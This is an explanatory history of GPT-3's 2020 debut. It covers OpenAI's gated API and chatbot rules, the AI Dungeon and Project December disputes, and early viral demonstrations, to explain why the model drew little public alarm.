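# GPT-3's 2020 debut during the COVID-19 pandemic and why it caused little public alarm

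## What GPT-3 was and how the public saw AI in early 2020

GPT-3 is a large language model, a program that can write because it was trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, presented it in a research paper in late May 2020, about eleven weeks after the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic. In June, the company began giving selected developers access through an API, an interface that let their programs send requests to the model running on OpenAI's computers.

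Technologists were enthusiastic about GPT-3, and newspapers covered it. The most famous piece was a Guardian article credited to GPT-3 itself. No broad public fear of AI followed. The reaction was different when OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) draws on 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites. Coverage rose tenfold in the six months after the launch, and journalists linked AI more closely with danger than before.

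GPT-3 caused little public alarm, even though it could already write short news articles that most readers could not tell from real ones. One possible explanation is the pandemic. Another is that ordinary people had no text-generation product until ChatGPT.

### How GPT-3 produced text

OpenAI trained GPT-3 using the same approach as its predecessor, GPT-2, but on a much larger scale. GPT-2's task, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), was to "predict the next word, given all of the previous words within some text". During GPT-3's training, OpenAI's computers processed a huge body of text, mostly from the web, and adjusted the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, to give a higher probability to the word that actually came next. To write, the model calculates which words or parts of words are likely to come next, picks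 one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, while GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, states that it had ten times as many parameters as any previous "non-sparse" language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every prediction.

A prompt is the text a person gives the model to continue. One prompt in the paper sets up a grammar exercise. It begins with the sentence "I eated the purple berries.", labelled "Poor English input". The corrected sentence, "I ate the purple berries.", appears below it, labelled "Good English output". More pairs follow in the same layout. A later pair gives the faulty sentence "The patient was died." and leaves a blank after the output label. GPT-3 filled in the blank with "The patient died."

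GPT-3 corrects the sentence because a correction is the most likely text to come next on a page laid out like that, not because anyone built a grammar checker into it. Its parameters stay fixed, so whatever it picks up from the examples lasts only as long as the prompt. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning and measured how much the examples helped. On TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one worked example added, and 71.2% with more examples.

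GPT-3 excited software developers because they could get usable results on many tasks by typing a few lines. The usual method at the time, fine-tuning, meant training a model further on thousands of labelled examples for each new task. GPT-3's results were uneven, though. It could often remove stray punctuation from a garbled word but could not spell a word backwards.

Continuing a text also differs from doing what someone asks. When the researchers gave GPT-3 the opening sentence of a news story, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and produced replies and follow-up tweets. It reliably produced news articles only after they put three real ones at the start of the prompt. Users in 2020 had to write a prompt that the text they wanted would naturally follow, which took some practice.

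### Could people tell the difference?

Brown and colleagues used this three-article prompt to test whether people could spot machine-written news. They took 25 headlines and subheadings from the website newser.com and had GPT-3 write an article of about 200 words for each. A program selected the model's outputs so that the researchers could not pick the best ones. About 80 people from the general US population then took a quiz that paired each headline with either the human article or the generated one, and rated how likely it was that a person or a machine had written each article. Other groups of about the same size took the quiz with articles from smaller models, and from a deliberately bad model included to check whether participants were paying attention.

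Participants identified the deliberately bad model's articles correctly 86% of the time. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as the models grew, from 76% for the smallest ordinary model to 55% for one with 13 billion parameters and 52% for GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. A second test used 12 longer articles from Reuters and generated versions of about 500 words, and accuracy for GPT-3 was again 52%. Only 12% of judgments were right about the most deceptive article, which concerned a split in the United Methodist Church.

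These percentages leave out people who answered "I don't know", and the test is weak evidence about readers who check facts. GPT-3 had no access to the events behind the headlines, so it made details up, and the researchers named factual errors as one of the better clues that a model had written an article. Still, *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), a study of how people judge generated text, also found that untrained evaluators could not distinguish GPT-3's writing from human writing in any of three domains. They tended to go by surface features and to underestimate what such models could do. Training them with examples did not reliably help.

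The May 2020 GPT-3 paper contained new evidence of a danger that had made headlines fifteen months earlier over the much weaker GPT-2.

### The GPT-2 scare of 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 and said it would not release the full model. Instead it published a version about 8% of the size. OpenAI said the full model could be used to generate misleading news articles, impersonate people online, automate abusive or fake posts on social media, and automate spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

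The headlines were less tentative. The Independent ran *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), and Fortune carried a Bloomberg story titled *This Article Is Fake News. But It's Also The Work of AI* (Kahn, 2019). Axios' *Text is the next horizon for deepfakes* (2019) raised the prospect of fake news on an industrial scale. GPT-2 dominated that week's AI coverage, according to TechTalks' *Why OpenAI's fake news warnings are a bit overblown* (2019).

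Part of the explanation is that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, so the stories appeared together. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* argued that the briefing had mixed up a particular model with the general ethics of releasing such models, and that most of the articles were more careful than their headlines. OpenAI's representatives later said that they had never known GPT-2 to be dangerous but had been unable to rule it out. Many language researchers were irritated. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, written the day after the announcement, described general amazement and concern, but a largely negative reaction among academics in the field, some of whom thought the model was nothing special and did not belong in the news.

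The alarm faded over the next nine months. OpenAI adopted a "staged release", publishing larger versions in May and August. In May a developer, Adam King, launched TalkToTransformer.com, a free web page where anyone could type a sentence and have GPT-2 continue it. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that by August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, which weakened the case for holding it back. The same update gave a reason for continued caution, because 72% of readers in one group had judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. But MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that OpenAI had found no attempts at malicious use and had seen several helpful applications, such as completing programmers' code.

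OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November 2019. It said in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. One of its research partners had shown that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and The Independent led its coverage with that finding. Gizmodo tried the full model on King's website and recommended it to readers as "a blast", finding it hard to describe as particularly dangerous.

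GPT-2 is the closest comparison case without a pandemic, and it provides mixed evidence about the pandemic's effect. It showed that a text generator could make alarming headlines in an ordinary news year. However, OpenAI's refusal to release the full model prompted those headlines more than any harm the program had done, and the alarm faded without a pandemic to displace it. It also faded while people could try the model for free, which suggests that access alone does not frighten people. A single case is limited evidence, especially since GPT-2 wrote noticeably worse than GPT-3 and the decline in alarm is inferred from the tone of the press rather than polling. The episode may also have made the warning less novel to journalists by 2020.

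### What AI danger meant by early 2020

News coverage is the best record of what people would have associated with dangerous AI when GPT-3 arrived, and most of it was not about machines that write. *AI in the headlines* (Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević, 2020) examined 254 English-language articles on the ethics of AI published between 2014 and 2018. The most common issue was prejudice, for example in software that treats minorities unfairly, with 57 articles. Privacy followed with 55, the difficulty of understanding automated decisions with 45, job losses with 39 and weapons with 29. Human extinction was not among the ten most common issues. Self-driving cars came up in 53 articles and chatbots in 12. The tone was mostly calm, with 173 articles classed as balanced or neutral and 55 as critical. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) found similar concerns in 3,661 articles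 on AI ethics from August 2018 to August 2019. The biggest theme was ethical guidelines, at 32%, followed by data privacy, facial recognition and biased algorithms.

Both samples consist of articles about ethics, so they could have missed stories about runaway machines that never used the word. Ryazanov and colleagues did find such stories in the wider literature. They reviewed studies of AI news from before ChatGPT and listed bias, job losses, loss of control, war and the "singularity" (a hypothetical point at which AI improves beyond human control) among the dangers journalists raised. Most of those studies found that coverage was positive overall but became slightly more negative over time, and one found that the volume of reporting had been falling since 2018. Ouchchy and colleagues contrasted the practical worries in the news with films and television, which often sensationalize the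 dangers of AI. A newspaper reader in early 2020 could therefore have known the idea of a machine uprising and considered it fiction, while seriously worrying about facial recognition.

### Attention, concern and existential risk

Public attention to a subject and public concern about it can move separately. Attention is how much people report on the subject, search for it, share it or talk about it, and counts of articles measure it. Concern is how worried people say they are. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports a survey of 2,000 Americans, who considered all 13 of the AI problems they were asked about important for companies and governments to manage carefully. This shows mild concern, since few people will call a problem unimportant once a researcher has named it. It does not show that the respondents had thought about AI at all that month.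 People can also pay attention without being concerned. The Gizmodo readers who spent an evening feeding silly sentences to GPT-2 paid it a good deal of attention and were probably not worried at all.

GPT-3 received plenty of attention, at least by the standards of its field. Dale (2020), in *GPT-3*, an industry column for language technologists, called its release clearly the most significant AI news event of the year. The puzzle is mainly why it caused so little concern. Someone can be very worried about AI because of biased hiring software, surveillance or fake news without giving any weight to existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanent loss of human control. A poll question about worry over AI in general cannot separate these two kinds of concern. The fears that OpenAI raised about GPT-2 were all of the first kind. If GPT-3 had set off a second, larger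 panic about fake news, concern about AI in general would have risen, but belief in existential risk might not have changed.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and withholds the full model |
| May 2019 | OpenAI releases a medium-sized GPT-2; TalkToTransformer.com opens to the public |
| August 2019 | OpenAI releases a version half the size of the full model |
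| 5 November 2019 | OpenAI releases the full GPT-2 |
| 11 March 2020 | The World Health Organization declares COVID-19 a pandemic |
| Late May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper |
| June 2020 | OpenAI opens the GPT-3 API to selected developers |
| September 2020 | The Guardian publishes its article credited to GPT-3; Microsoft obtains an exclusive licence to the model |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |

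## Who could use GPT-3 and what OpenAI allowed them to build

OpenAI announced its API, the company's first commercial product, on 11 June 2020, about two weeks after the GPT-3 paper. It opened as a private beta, which only approved applicants could use, and had a waiting list until November 2021. Approved developers could experiment, but they needed a second approval before offering an application to the public. OpenAI was especially reluctant to approve chatbots with no fixed subject or task, of which ChatGPT later became the best-known example.

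### From application to live product

Developers had to request access and wait. In its launch post, OpenAI (2020) named a few organisations already in the beta, including the search company Algolia, the study-tools company Quizlet and the discussion site Reddit. Academics could apply through a separate programme. By September 2020 it had tens of thousands of applicants, and OpenAI was starting with "a very limited number of researchers", giving priority to work on fairness and representation.

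Approved developers could send prompts to GPT-3 and receive continuations, which OpenAI described as "text in, text out". Developers could also try prompts on a web page called the Playground. OpenAI limited how much text each customer could generate and how quickly. According to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI also capped the length of each output because it expected propagandists to want long articles.

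Before an application went live, the developer had to submit it to OpenAI for a "production review." Reviewers asked whether OpenAI currently supported that kind of use, how open-ended and risky the application was, how the developer planned to handle misuse, and who would use it. Tingiris (2021), in *Exploring GPT-3*, a handbook for developers, warned that OpenAI judged every app case by case and that developers could find out whether an app would pass only by submitting it. In *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, jkane asked whether reviewers cared how original or compelling an idea was. An OpenAI employee replied that the main purpose was safety, and that the company tried to give rejected developers enough feedback to fix their products.

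OpenAI could also withdraw its approval. Every request passed through its computers, so it could scan what people typed and what GPT-3 wrote back. It said it would end access for uses such as harassment, intentional deception, radicalization, spam and astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign). It said it would also cut off applications with too few safeguards against misuse by their own users.

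### Why OpenAI kept the model to itself

OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access instead of letting anyone download the model. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that few besides bigger companies could have used a downloaded copy, and OpenAI hoped an API would be within reach of smaller businesses. Finally, OpenAI found it hard to predict what people would do with the model, and an API let it cut off customers who misused GPT-3, which it could not do once people had their own copies.

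The misuse argument came from OpenAI's experience with GPT-2. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, including OpenAI staff. One staff member described the API as following up on "some unfinished business from GPT-2". OpenAI had delayed the spread of GPT-2 but could not control it, because other groups could build their own versions. Training GPT-3 took more than 100 times as much computation. Shevlane argues that this slowed replication and left people who wanted such a model with little choice but to go through OpenAI, which was the only reason its rules had force.

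Jason Rohrer, a game designer who built a GPT-3 chatbot and came to resent OpenAI's rules, gave some support to the cost argument. He told the programming podcast CodeNewbie in 2021 that even the much smaller GPT-2 needed a graphics card costing $7,000 to $10,000 to run at home. He also complained that developers were "beholden" to OpenAI and had to pay for every request because they had no copy of GPT-3 to run themselves.

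AI researchers usually publish a model along with the paper about it, so that others can check the results and build on the work. Shevlane calls the API "a stark break" from this practice. Academics could study GPT-3 only through the same interface as OpenAI's customers, and Shevlane thought academic access could be improved somewhat.

In September 2020 OpenAI granted Microsoft, one of its major backers, an exclusive licence to GPT-3's underlying technology, according to WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). Developers could still use GPT-3 through the API. But the licence strengthened the critics' argument, because OpenAI had presented the API as a way to spread the benefits of powerful models beyond large companies, and the only outside company with a licence to the technology itself was among the largest in the world. OpenAI's need for money explains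 the licence better than either of its other reasons does.

Safety was still more than a pretext, because OpenAI turned away products that developers wanted to build and sell.

### The rules on chatbots

In the 18 September 2020 version of its launch post, OpenAI said that a key factor in its reviews was how open-ended an application was. Open-ended applications allowed "frictionless generation of large amounts of customizable text via arbitrary prompts", and OpenAI considered them "especially susceptible to misuse". Developers could make an application safer by having a person check the output, filtering it, limiting its length or keeping it to certain topics. ChatGPT, a free web page where anyone could ask for almost any kind of text, closely fits this description of a risky product.

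The company's use case guidelines were more specific, and developers quoted them on the forum. In one thread, *Safety guidance*, a developer copied out the section on chatbots. OpenAI occasionally approved bots for social conversation if they had very strong controls on their topics, but it did not encourage them and warned that "the bar for being approved is rather high". It banned flirtatious, romantic and sexual chatbots, and friendship bots that could discuss anything faced a "very high bar". The thread is undated, but its participants used the name the guidelines had until November 2021.

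One developer, who was building a chatbot called Raven, was not sure whether OpenAI's guidelines banned open-ended chatbots. The developer eventually wanted Raven to handle anything a human could, including crisis intervention. Someone who appeared to be an OpenAI employee replied that "today open-ended chatbots are a disallowed use case". After the developer pointed out that the guidelines did not quite forbid them, the answer softened to a high bar for any bot that could discuss every subject, mainly because its developer would have to prevent harmful, spammy or unsafe conversations.

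In practice, this was close to a ban, with exceptions. In another thread, *using GPT-3?*, a developer reported getting an open-ended friendship bot through review after writing fixed responses to certain topics, so that GPT-3 did not have to generate them. The bot tended to forget what its user had said after about five sentences, and the developer enjoyed the conversations only about 55% of the time. Another participant cited talks by the founder and the head of AI of Replika, a companion app, as evidence that the app used GPT-3 for some replies.

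OpenAI was more permissive about chatbots with a narrow purpose. In *Are we allowed to create public-facing (custom trained) support chat bots*, Christiaan asked about a bot that would answer technical questions on a company's website and learned that this was "a good use case" with precedents.

Some developers found the distinction hard to accept. One complained in *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots* that the rules seemed arbitrary and that a change had ruled out an application halfway through development. A reply quoted OpenAI's documentation on the risks. A chatbot might give someone false information in a medical emergency, persuade users to believe harmful things about groups of people, encourage self-destructive behaviour or incite violence. Limiting chatbots to "a clear business or user-value purpose" would reduce the danger. A sceptic in the thread answered that none of this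 explained the ban on flirtation and that OpenAI simply wanted to avoid bad publicity. But another developer had reason for caution, because their unfiltered general-knowledge bot, which gave good travel advice about Hawaii, kept telling them during testing that it was not racist to use racist words.

OpenAI could have had both safety and publicity in mind, and whatever its motives, the rules probably helped keep GPT-3 out of alarming headlines. Newspapers would readily have covered a chatbot that insulted its users or encouraged them to hurt themselves.

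### What reached the public instead

The applications that passed review were mostly business tools, with some games and entertainment. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (March 2021) put their number at more than 300. Tens of thousands of developers were building on the API, and GPT-3 was generating an average of 4.5 billion words a day. OpenAI's examples included Viable, which summarised customer feedback for companies, and Algolia's search tool, which found answers to readers' questions in a news archive. Fable Studio used GPT-3 to write dialogue for Lucy, a character from a virtual-reality story.

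Users of these products did not necessarily know they were using GPT-3. In *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?*, Harish asked whether a developer could simply refer to "AI" and was told that developers did not have to name OpenAI or GPT-3, as long as users did not think a human was writing to them. Someone could therefore read a GPT-3 summary at work with no reason to connect it to anything in the news. The 4.5 billion words measure how heavily developers and their customers used the model, not how many people had heard of it.

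Two products came much closer to giving the public an open-ended chatbot, and OpenAI ended up in a dispute over each of them.

### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a player types what their character does or says, and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude, a startup in Utah, launched it in December 2019 with GPT-2 and attracted 100,000 players that month. Latitude added GPT-3 in July 2020. *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December* (Mitchell, 2022) reports that the GPT-2 version was free, while the GPT-3 version, called Dragon, required a paid subscription. Players could edit the model's text or ask for another attempt until they had the story they wanted.

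The game let players type anything and take the story anywhere, the kind of open-ended use that OpenAI considered risky. Yet OpenAI promoted it as an example of what GPT-3 could do, and WIRED reported that Latitude did not have to use the filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content that OpenAI required of most customers. According to OpenAI's website, the game had more than 20,000 players a day by spring 2021. That figure includes both versions of the game, so the number using GPT-3 was probably smaller.

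In April 2021 OpenAI said a new monitoring system had found players generating stories that depicted sexual encounters involving children. It told Latitude to act immediately. "This is not the future for AI that any of us want," said Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Latitude introduced a filter on 26 April without warning its players, who soon complained that innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop" triggered it. They also objected to Latitude's plan to have staff read flagged stories, which they had considered private. Around the same time, a player discovered a security flaw that exposed every story in the game. He analysed 188,000 of them and found words suggesting sexually explicit content in 31%. OpenAI then made Latitude use OpenAI's filtering technology.

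The scandal attracted press attention and plenty of anger, but much of the anger was about censorship and privacy. Some of the players had spent nine months with one of the least restricted versions of GPT-3, and they wanted Latitude to leave it alone. One veteran player described the improvement in storytelling when GPT-3 arrived as "heavenly". Paying enthusiasts for a fantasy game are a poor sample of the public, but their reaction fits the earlier experience with GPT-2, when free access did not frighten the people who tried it.

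### Project December

Rohrer's chatbot site, Project December, offered the open-ended conversation that OpenAI's guidelines discouraged. It began as a pandemic project, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021). Rohrer connected it to GPT-3 with a borrowed credential and opened it in September 2020. Visitors could buy 1,000 credits for $5 and spend them on conversations with artificial characters.

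GPT-3 had no built-in way to take turns in a conversation, which made it harder to build a chatbot on it. When given the start of a dialogue, it would often write the human's next line as well as its own, so Rohrer's software had to handle the extra text. The software also stopped a character from repeating its own last reply or echoing what the user had just typed. Users created a new character by writing a short introductory paragraph and one sample line of speech. Project December sent these to GPT-3 along with the conversation so far, and had to resend the history for each reply so that the character could refer back to it.

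Conversation was an expensive use of GPT-3 because OpenAI charged for the words in the prompt as well as those in the reply, at a rate that Rohrer remembered as roughly six cents per thousand. He had seen AI Dungeon's creator face computing bills of $20,000 a month while offering free demonstrations, and decided to pass the cost on to users. A hundred credits bought about 100 replies from a GPT-2 character but only about 16 from a GPT-3 one. When the credits ran out, the character became incoherent and "died". Mitchell describes an interface that imitated an old computer terminal and barely explained the site's purpose, so it suited curious hobbyists better than casual visitors.

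Project December's main character was Samantha, who was friendly and warm. For $5, anyone could also talk to C41N, an evil AI that thought of humans as cockroaches and wanted to destroy them. The press became interested in Project December because of a grieving man rather than because of C41N.

Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian, bought a Project December account in September 2020 and used it to simulate his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, who had died eight years earlier. Newshub's *Man creates $5 AI bot to chat with dead fiancee* (2021) reported that he had trained the software on her old Facebook and text messages. According to Rohrer, Barbeau wrote a short description of her and gave one example of how she texted, and GPT-3 continued from there. Rohrer's version fits better with how GPT-3 worked. After the San Francisco Chronicle told the story in July 2021, Project December, which had received little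 attention, suddenly became popular.

Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity. Futurism reported that within days of the article, OpenAI raised concerns that people could make their chatbots racist or overtly sexual, and told him to restrict the site or close it. OpenAI's terms included an automated monitoring tool. Rohrer refused, and on 1 September 2021 he announced on Twitter that he had received "Samantha's death sentence" by email. Samantha ran for a while on weaker models before he shut it down. Ten days later he urged anyone planning to use the GPT-3 API to stop, and NDTV (2021) reported that he accused the company of destroying people's "life's work".

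Rohrer's main objection was that Project December's users were consenting adults. He considered talking with a chatbot the most private conversation possible, since no other person took part, and he did not want to involve himself in how people used Samantha. He called the idea that such chatbots could be dangerous "laughable" and OpenAI's position "a hyper-moral stance". As he understood it, the company feared that a chatbot might tell users to kill themselves or tell them how to vote.

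OpenAI did not answer a request for comment from The Register, which broke the story, so this account of its reasoning comes largely from the man it cut off. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) gives a different reason, that users were imitating real people without their explicit consent. It also describes the cut-off as temporary, whereas the 2021 news reports presented it as final. The site later returned, but with its own models.

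OpenAI's published rules support Rohrer's account at least partly. They discouraged open-ended companions, banned sexual ones and required safeguards against misuse by end users. Neither side's concerns involved existential risk. Rohrer told CodeNewbie that the possibility of Samantha escaping into the world was too remote to discuss.

### How OpenAI relaxed the rules

OpenAI relaxed its limits on who could use GPT-3 before its limits on what they could build. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) records each revision of the rules since February 2021. The table also includes the end of the waitlist.

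| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 26 February 2021 | OpenAI clarifies that it does not permit generators of tweets and Instagram posts |
| 12 March 2021 | It adds detailed requirements for cases it judges individually |
| 4 August 2021 | It adds rules on generating computer code |
| 15 November 2021 | It adds content guidelines and renames the "Use case guidelines" as "Usage guidelines" |
| 18 November 2021 | It ends the waitlist |
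| 19 January 2022 | It simplifies the rules on writing advertising copy and articles |
| 9 March 2022 | It reorganises the rules under the name "App Review" |
| 7 June 2022 | It sorts applications into categories with corresponding requirements |
| 25 October 2022 | It lets developers launch without waiting for approval |
| 9 November 2022 | It stops requiring developers to register their applications |

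When the waitlist ended, developers in supported countries could sign up and start using GPT-3 the same day. OpenAI (2021) attributed the decision to progress with its safeguards, including a free content filter, models that followed instructions better and the ability to monitor for misuse. It still reviewed apps before launch. The new content guidelines prohibited hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual material, political persuasion, spam, deception and malware. OpenAI said it banned adult content because its system could not reliably tell harmful examples from acceptable ones, the problem Latitude had run into seven months earlier.

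In its March 2022 retrospective, OpenAI reported that it had stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared for political disinformation, but it also encountered spam for dubious medical products and people acting out racist fantasies, which it had either not foreseen or not expected to be so common. In a pilot study, the cap on output length had little effect on violations. OpenAI came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be a greater risk than long fake articles. This is the company's own assessment, published without statistics. If it is accurate, the misuse OpenAI caught was unpleasant and varied, but none of it was on the scale that the warnings about GPT-2 had suggested.

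By October 2022, OpenAI's review consisted largely of a registration form that asked for a description of about two sentences and a link to a screen recording of less than two minutes. Developers could launch as soon as they submitted it, as long as they followed the rules and sent OpenAI an identifier for each end user. In *New Open AI App Review Process*, a developer described the change as "a sort of self-assessment" and wrote that apps would no longer have to queue for approval, but their owners could lose their investment if OpenAI later found a violation. On 9 November, three weeks before launching ChatGPT, OpenAI dropped registration and relied on automated and manual monitoring instead.

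## How demonstrations spread among people who could not use the model

Excitement about GPT-3 came in mid-July 2020, about seven weeks after the paper, because people outside OpenAI then began showing what the model could write. Programmers had already noticed the paper. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with them, it received 431 points and 291 comments, more than any of the later write-ups listed in Lambda's *GPT-3 A Hitchhiker's Guide*. But it was a technical document of about 70 pages, and at first only a few companies and researchers could use the API. In July OpenAI began admitting more people from the waitlist. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* described this as "drip-feeding" the software to selected applicants.

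Many of the new testers posted their results on Twitter. Page Street Labs' *GPT-3 and A Typology of Hype*, an essay by the machine-learning researcher Delip Rao, reported that GPT-3 went viral over a weekend, "at least in Tech Twitter". Rao noticed that OpenAI was publishing very little, unlike with GPT-2, and suspected a deliberate strategy of letting early testers do the advertising. Whether or not OpenAI planned it, enthusiasts introduced GPT-3 in July 2020 by showing off things they had made with it, whereas news of GPT-2 had started with the company's warning about fake news.

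### Four demonstrations

Sharif Shameem, a web developer, built a tool that used GPT-3 to turn written descriptions of web pages into code, then displayed the result. His prompts included "a button that looks like a watermelon" and a request for large red text welcoming readers to a newsletter, with a blue "Subscribe" button. When he asked for the Google logo, a search box and two light grey buttons with suitable labels, he got a copy of Google's homepage, Business Insider reported. He later had GPT-3 write small working apps. John Carmack, a programmer famous for the video game Doom, wrote that the discovery that GPT-3 could "sort of write code" produced "a slight shiver". Shameem had a commercial reason to show GPT-3 at its best, since he was also chief executive of Debuild, a startup turning the tool into a product, and tweeted a sign-up form for it.

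On 18 July Jordan Singer, tweeting as jsngr (2020), announced "This changes everything" and presented a plugin for Figma, a program for designing websites and apps. The user described a screen in words and the plugin drew it. GPT-3, given a few examples, only converted the description into a simplified text version of the design. Ordinary code translated that into Figma's format, arranged the layout, and fetched photographs and icons from existing collections. Singer conceded in a reply that the plugin was doing more at this stage "than I'd like to admit". Anyone who saw only the first tweet could easily have credited GPT-3 with all of the work.

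Arram Sabeti, a developer and artist in San Francisco, published a collection of GPT-3's writing on 9 July under the title *GPT-3: An AI that's eerily good at writing almost anything*. One prompt introduced a hard-boiled detective screenplay about Harry Potter, supposedly by Raymond Chandler. GPT-3 made Potter a haggard private eye who broods over a photograph of a blonde, then punches a stranger in the jaw. It also wrote a user manual for the flux capacitor, the time-travel device from *Back to the Future*, that listed three empty beer cans and one chicken among the essential supplies. The manual gave the warm-up time as 30 minutes in one sentence and 15 seconds in the next, but such a contradiction does little harm to a joke. Sabeti called the results "hilarious and frightening" and thought that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as broadly capable as people, might not be far away.

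Kevin Lacker, a software engineer, tested GPT-3 to find where it broke down. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, posted on 6 July, he used a prompt that OpenAI suggested for question-answering, made up of five factual questions with correct answers, such as who was president of the United States in 1955. He added his own questions and let GPT-3 fill in the answers. It correctly answered that a giraffe has two eyes and that Toledo is in the northwest corner of Ohio. When asked why animals don't have three legs, it answered that they would fall over.

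GPT-3 also answered that a pencil is heavier than a toaster, that the sun has one eye and that Queen Elizabeth I was president of the United States in 1600. It gave nine thousand and ninety-nine as the number before 10,000. When Lacker asked the made-up question "How do you sporgle a morgle?", it answered that you use a sporgle. When he asked whether it understood his questions, it answered yes. He judged GPT-3 impressive in some areas and "clearly subhuman" in others.

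### How testers chose what to show

Lacker used the same standard prompt throughout, so he was not choosing wording to make GPT-3 look better or worse. Other testers were more selective, and some said so. Sabeti wrote that about two thirds of the examples in his first collection were the best of a few tries. Raphaël Millière, a philosopher at Columbia University, had GPT-3 write a reply to philosophers' essays about it and admitted to "cherry-picking at two levels", according to Synced's *As Its GPT-3 Model Wows the World* (2020). Some of the sentences were not GPT-3's first attempt, and he shared only the two most interesting replies. Twitter users then narrowed the selection further by sharing the examples that amazed them.

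Max Woolf, a data scientist at BuzzFeed, gave GPT-3 his own tweets to imitate and estimated that 30–40% of the results were usable. If each attempt has the same, independent chance of success, someone who generates five tweets has an 83–92% chance of getting at least one usable tweet. A feed containing only tweets selected this way would look almost flawless, even though most of what GPT-3 wrote was unusable.

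Woolf's estimate for GPT-2, however, had been 5–10%, and at that rate five attempts would produce a good tweet only 23–41% of the time. Selection exaggerated GPT-3's abilities, but it cannot explain the whole difference, because people could pick out GPT-2's best work too. Woolf's figures rest on his own judgment of what was funny, and they are weak evidence about other tasks. For code, he thought that if a usable component took three tries, a programmer might do better to write it by hand.

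Later in July, Sabeti ran a test without selecting the best results. In *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, he asked for the opening of a story called "They Come From The Earth" by an invented author. He used four introductory lines and published the first five stories that each one produced. He excluded four of the 24 attempts because they produced something other than a story, such as a summary or a copyright notice. The line "Here is an award winning short story" produced a story in which a crowd gathered to see a ship "like pilgrims at an altar". When the line attributed the story to fanfiction.net, a site for amateur writers, one result had children running home to tell their parents about some cockroaches. The fanfiction.net stories also contained more spelling and grammar mistakes.

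Sabeti had predicted this order of quality and then judged it himself, so the comparison is informal, but it still shows why a single output proved so little. He pointed out that a failure might only mean that the prompt was bad. Lacker's post linked to examples in which other testers had got GPT-3 to cope with nonsense questions by including some in the prompt.

Most readers could not settle such questions by trying GPT-3 themselves. Synced reported that Gary Marcus, a New York University professor and prominent critic of systems like it, had repeatedly asked for access without getting it. Millière had no API access either and used the paid version of AI Dungeon. He said a serious assessment would need the API, many trials per task and no cherry-picking.

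A few testers opened their projects to visitors. Dynamically Typed's *One month in, GPT-3-powered OpenAI API demos take the web by storm* listed Learn From Anyone, a site where people could ask a simulated Elon Musk about rockets, and AI|Writer, which answered emails addressed to historical figures. One software developer tried Learn From Anyone and suggested in *Fun with GPT-3* (2020) that a longer prompt would improve it, but he could not test this because the prompt belonged to the site's creator. People who posted demonstrations on Twitter often left out their prompts too.

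By this time OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was trying to calm people down. "The GPT-3 hype is way too much," he tweeted. He called the model impressive but said that it had serious weaknesses and sometimes made very silly mistakes. He added that AI would change the world and that GPT-3 was "just a very early glimpse". His tweet was much milder than the company's warnings about GPT-2, and it addressed people who were too enthusiastic rather than frightened.

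### Liam Porr's blog

Liam Porr, a computer science student at the University of California, Berkeley, who later ran GPT-3 for the Guardian's article, tried the model on readers who did not know that a model had written the text. He had no access himself. A PhD student who had access agreed to help but would not share the credentials, so Porr sent him prompts and settings by message.

Porr started a blog under the pseudonym Adolos. For each post he wrote the title and introduction and added a photo, and GPT-3 wrote the rest. He picked the best of several outputs and published it with very little editing, according to TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3*. His few edits included correcting a Bob Dylan quotation that GPT-3 had credited to Emerson. He chose self-help because he thought GPT-3 was good at "beautiful language that touches emotion, not hard logic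 and rational thinking".

His first post, "Feeling unproductive? Maybe you should stop overthinking", reached number one on Hacker News, with 198 points and 71 comments. Its advice was thin. A thread titled *AI generated productivity blog reaches top of hacker news* on a forum for Mac users quoted its tip for becoming more creative: "the best way is to just do it!"

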